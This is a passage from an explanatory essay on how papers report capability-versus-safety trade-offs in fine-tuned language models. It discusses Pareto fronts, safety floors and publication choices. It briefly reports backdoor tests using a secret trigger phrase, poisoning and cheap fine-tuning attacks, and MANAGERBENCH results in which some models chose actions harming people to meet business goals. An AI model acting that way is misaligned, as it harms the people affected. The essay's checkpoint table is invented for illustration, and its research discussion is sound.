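Fixing the region in advance has limits too. Researchers usually know from earlier work where their method does well, so they can commit to that region. A dated plan shows when they wrote it, but not whether they had already run the experiment. A team could also write several plans and publish only the one that worked. Even a region chosen honestly can be unhelpful. If both teams had agreed on a floor of 90, they would have reported a one-point lead for the nine checkpoints, and the operator of a service that needs 95% would not have learned about P.

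A team should publish all its scores as well as the comparison it committed to in advance. It can also point out an interesting region that it noticed only after seeing the scores, provided it says so and, ideally, tests the finding on new prompts.

### What safe fine-tuning papers report

Recent papers on safe fine-tuning often describe their goal as a better trade-off between capability and safety. Their published results range from single points to sweeps, and they don't always report the two scores together.

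*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents WSR-Tune, a method that rewrites the model's weights in a new coordinate system based on the model's internal activity when it processes harmful prompts and refusals. This is meant to concentrate safety-relevant information in fewer numbers. The method then freezes a share ρ of the rewritten weights, choosing those to which the safety loss is most sensitive, and trains the rest. A higher ρ protects more of the original behaviour but leaves less room to learn the task.

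Kim and colleagues' opening table compares safety at several levels of freezing but omits task accuracy, so a reader can't tell how each level affects it. Safety is scored as an average over four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 53.84, and freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights lowers this to 33.95, 21.44 and 18.43. WSR-Tune scores 14.67 with only 10% frozen. Kim and colleagues also state their goal as a floor on safety, allowing the safety loss to rise by at most ε. But the method takes ρ as its setting, so a team would have to measure the finished model to find the ε it had achieved.

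In a second sweep, Zhang and colleagues varied the length of training. Attacks on the Llama model succeeded 1.5% of the time before training. After 20 passes through a set of maths problems, they succeeded 14.5% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.3% with the best existing defence tested. This table, too, gives only safety results. Safety kept getting worse with more training in these experiments, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw it partly recover, so a report that covers only one training length could overstate or understate the loss of safety.

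Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, compare one setting of each method. Their method penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and it increases the penalty when a batch of training data looks risky. If s is the estimated risk, from 0 to 1, the weight on the penalty is

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

With bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.25 gets a penalty weight of 0.3. After the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 300 harmful examples, 5.69% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 13.67% for an existing constrained method and 96.92% with no defence. The main tables give only safety results, with their spreads, and the usefulness results are in an appendix.

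Even these safety tables contain a trade-off. In one test, Goel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase was present. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the constrained method, attacks succeeded 2% of the time without the phrase and 44.33% with it. With the adaptive method, the rates were 12.67% and 18%. The spreads around these figures are wide. Still, a company worried about poisoned training data might choose a different model from one worried about ordinary misuse, and a single safety score would hide the difference.

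*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reports task accuracy and harmful replies side by side for 12 tasks and two models. A small network attached to the fine-tuned model scores each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the system refuses prompts that score above 0.5. On the Llama model, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5%, while harmful replies on one set of prompts fell from 22.4% to 0.1%. The average doesn't show two larger losses, of 3.5 points on classifying news articles and 3.4 on a set of general instructions.

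These are single points because the threshold is always 0.5. As with refusal markers, the team could have calculated a whole curve from the scores it already had. Another of its tests comes close to a front. It varies the number of calibration prompts, and the small network is built from the model's responses to them. With 25 prompts, average accuracy over four tasks was 60.2% and no harmful replies got through. With 50, the figures were 61.6% and 0.1%, and with 200 they were 61.7% and 0.3%. Aliev and colleagues present this as a search for the best number of prompts and settle on 50, though a very cautious customer might prefer 25.

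Publishing both scores helps only if they belong to the same model. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026), for example, reports safety after fine-tuning on general instructions, and usefulness after separate fine-tuning on common-sense questions. Both results are informative, but they can't be plotted as a single point because they come from different models.

### Showing harm and needless caution together

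Task accuracy is also a weak test of needless refusals. News articles and maths problems rarely sound dangerous, so a model could handle all of them and still refuse a nurse who asks about a lethal dose. A report therefore needs a separate score for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for models that make management decisions. In each of 1,428 scenarios, the model chooses between an action that meets its business goal but harms people and a safer action that serves the goal less well. In another 1,012 scenarios, the harm falls on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and a sensible manager would accept it. The paper reports how often a model avoids harming people and how often it chooses to damage objects, and plots one rate against the other.

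The eight configurations tested all use models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without a limit on its thinking. Only Gemini with the thinking limit is dominated. The other seven form the Pareto front, and the best choice among them depends on the minimum the reader will accept.

| Floor on avoiding harm to people (%) | Best configuration | Avoids harm to people (%) | Accepts damage to objects (%) |
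|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.87 | 12.85 |
| 85 | GPT-5, high effort | 87.46 | 44.07 |
| 50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no limit | 56.02 | 84.58 |
| 40 | GPT-4o | 44.05 | 97.33 |
| None | Qwen3-8B | 6.86 | 98.32 |

Simhi and colleagues also combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. It ranks Gemini first (67.40) and GPT-4o (60.65) above GPT-5 at high effort (58.61), although, more than half the time, GPT-4o chose the option that harms people. Few employers would agree with that ranking, but they can ignore it and use the chart instead. A model's position on the chart can also change with the prompt. When the researchers added a sentence stressing the importance of the goal, some models' safety scores fell by more than ten points.

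A developer could use the same layout in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. If the card gives the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals for the released settings only, customers see just one of the possible trade-offs. Adding results for a stricter and a looser setting would show them how much lower each rate could have been and how the other would have changed.

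Some leaderboards for AI agents plot accuracy against running cost, and these charts are fairly easy to use. Suppose one agent completes 80% of tasks at $0.10 each, and another completes 85% at $0.50. For a firm with 10,000 tasks a month, the second agent completes 500 more for an extra $4,000, or $8 per extra task. The firm probably knows whether that is worth paying. It has no comparable price for a harmful answer, and the person harmed may not be a customer. Readers of a chart of accuracy against safety therefore have more to decide, and are more tempted to choose accuracy when other people would bear the harm.

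### Measuring the trade-off to choose one design

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write as developers who usually have to pick one design. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they want researchers to expand the Pareto front, typically by making a safe design perform better. In the invented set, raising C's accuracy from 66% to 72% without making it less safe would make C dominate D, so nobody would have to accept D's extra unsafe answers.

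Until then, developers often have to choose one design because building several would be too expensive or complex. Shah and colleagues want them to measure the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use. For example, developers deciding whether an AI system should reason in a form that people can read should measure how much this helps people supervise the system and how much it reduces performance on realistic tasks. Sometimes it doesn't reduce performance at all. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have become both more capable and easier to oversee.

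This is sound advice for whoever makes the choice, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the result. A company could measure all nine checkpoints, choose D for good reasons and tell the public only about D.

#### Which open questions have moved?

In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* listed six groups of open questions about these trade-offs. The most progress has been on "knobs", settings that let a practitioner trade performance for safety. Penalty weights, frozen shares and refusal thresholds now do this, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a setting chosen for one task may not suit another.

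Researchers also know more about how the trade-off depends on the setting in which a model works. *Foundational Challenges* asked how agents differ from chat assistants, and several studies, including *MANAGERBENCH*, now measure what models choose to do as well as what they write. Researchers have made less progress on measuring safety consistently, since changing the judge or prompt can still reverse a result. It is harder to tell which trade-offs matter most while papers reduce safety to one number.

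Another question was whether developers could build "savants", models that excel in some fields but know nothing about others, such as weapons. A year later, Shah and colleagues wrote that removing a dangerous capability had so far proved difficult and might also make a model worse at useful work.

Whether the trade-offs are fundamental remains an open question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as a loss of general performance that safety training inevitably causes, and notes that newer methods reduce this loss without quite removing it. Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not fundamental" and that it results from methods that don't adapt to risk. Their experiments show that one fixed penalty was not optimal. But someone still has to choose the bounds β_min and β_max, and that choice may trade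 safety against learning just as the fixed penalty did. A Pareto front over several pairs of bounds would test the claim better.

### If safety is a floor

Many people would object to charting a model with 66% safe answers at all. In their view, safety is a minimum requirement, so E, F and G aren't options and the part of the front below that minimum is irrelevant.

Decisions about releasing models often depend on whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it missed the company's standard on staying within the scope of a task, even though it had improved on "laziness". Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe capability thresholds, levels of skill at which misuse could cause severe harm. If tests show that a model is below the threshold, developers can argue that it needs no special protection, but if it is above, they must show that their safeguards are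 strong enough.

How safe a model must be therefore depends on what it can do. A model that gives unsafe replies to 34% of harmful prompts may do little damage if those replies contain only what a web search would reveal. The same rate could be unacceptable in a model that can help design a pathogen. If the checkpoints on a front differ in how much dangerous information they can provide, a single safety floor may be too strict at one end of the front and too lenient at the other.

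A safety floor isn't enough by itself, either. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method in which an agent generates corrections to its own failures and learns from the best ones. The safest correction is often to refuse the task, so the method sets minimum values for usefulness, avoiding broad refusals and following a valid course of action. Among the corrections that meet these minimums, it keeps the undominated ones and uses a combined score only to choose between them.

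The main reply to the floor argument is that readers set different floors. The homework service needs 97%, and the hospital in earlier examples has needed 90% or 93%. If a team publishes only the checkpoints above its own floor, it sets that floor for everyone. Readers with a higher floor lose nothing, but readers with a lower one can't see some of the checkpoints they would accept, and nobody outside the team can judge whether the floor was sensible.

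The floor argument is convincing for deciding which models to release but much less convincing for deciding which scores to publish, because a team can publish E's scores without letting anyone use E.

### Whether to publish the low-safety end

Reporting the low-safety end of the front shows how much capability a developer gives up by setting a minimum safety level. It also helps people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes. If two similar training runs give 78% and 66% safe answers, they need to know which settings to avoid. Publishing the full front also makes selective reporting harder, because a team can't end its chart just before the point where a rival's model does better.

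Part of the case against is that a precise recipe for G would help someone who wanted a capable but unsafe model. But an attacker would gain very little from the table of nine checkpoints, because easy methods already exist. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 through a commercial service, were enough to compromise GPT-3.5.

Commercial pressure may be the bigger risk. A sales team that sees G's 77% will ask why customers are getting 71%, and a competitor may advertise the higher number without the safety score. Publishing the capability and safety scores together makes this a little harder but doesn't prevent it.

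Teams should usually publish the scores of the low-safety checkpoints and keep their weights private. They can describe the settings that produced these checkpoints in enough detail for others to avoid them. The exception is when the task itself is dangerous. If a checkpoint is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control systems and helps anyone who asks, the team has reason to show the results to a regulator or a few trusted researchers and publish only a summary.

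#### Offering two points

A developer doesn't always have to choose a single point on the Pareto front. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes. They also discuss removing text about misaligned AI from training data, which might make a model safer but less useful for safety research. They propose training a separate variant for that research, with stronger safeguards.

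Suppose a company offers D to the public and F to vetted professionals. D gives eight unsafe replies per hundred harmful prompts, and F gives 22. If one public request in a hundred is harmful, a million requests to D will produce 800 unsafe replies. If one professional request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests to F will produce 22. F therefore produces fewer unsafe replies despite its worse safety score, as long as the vetting works and nobody steals an account. A few very serious replies could still do more harm than hundreds of minor ones.

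A report on two versions should therefore give both scores for each version, describe who may use it, and estimate how often those users make harmful requests. Two points still don't show the whole trade-off, so the public can't tell whether E would have been a reasonable compromise.

### A filled-in report for the nine checkpoints

The report below is for the hospital, but other readers can use it too. The training settings and scores are invented. All runs used the same learning rate but differed in the share of safety examples in the data or the number of passes through it. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, based on 1,000 task questions and 500 harmful prompts.

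| Checkpoint | Safety examples (%) | Passes | Task accuracy (%) | Safe answers (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 | 52 ± 3.1 | 98 ± 1.2 | On the front, in the region |
| B | 30 | 3 | 60 ± 3.0 | 97 ± 1.5 | On the front, in the region |
| C | 20 | 3 | 66 ± 2.9 | 93 ± 2.2 | On the front, in the region |
| D | 15 | 3 | 71 ± 2.8 | 92 ± 2.4 | On the front, in the region |
| E | 10 | 3 | 74 ± 2.7 | 86 ± 3.0 | On the front, below the floor |
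| F | 5 | 3 | 76 ± 2.6 | 78 ± 3.6 | On the front, below the floor |
| G | 0 | 3 | 77 ± 2.6 | 66 ± 4.2 | On the front, below the floor |
| H | 15 | 1 | 68 ± 2.9 | 90 ± 2.6 | Dominated by D |
| I | 10 | 1 | 73 ± 2.8 | 80 ± 3.5 | Dominated by E |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose preference | The hospital's safety officer set a floor of 90% safe answers. The training team chose the objectives and the test prompts. |
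| When | Before training began. Nobody has changed the floor since. |
| Region | Undominated checkpoints with a measured score of at least 90% safe answers, in percentage points without normalisation: A, B, C and D. |
| Recommendation | D, the most accurate checkpoint in the region, if it passes a further test on 1,000 new harmful prompts. |
| Why another test | The team can be 95% confident only that D's true safety score is above about 90.0%, which leaves no margin over the floor. |
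| Uncertain comparisons | The tests can't reliably separate A from B or C from D on safety. H may not really be dominated. |
| Possible better checkpoints | The team didn't vary the learning rate, so this front may fall short of what the model could achieve. |
| Not tested | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, separate scores for each dangerous subject, and running cost. |
| Cost of the floor | Up to six points of accuracy, the difference between D and G. |
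| What the team will release | D's weights go to the hospital. The team publishes every score but keeps the weights of E, F and G private. |

The homework service's operator can find B in the same table without contacting the team, and can see that B's true safety score might be as low as 95.5%. The rival team can add P, Q and R and check its claim at any floor.
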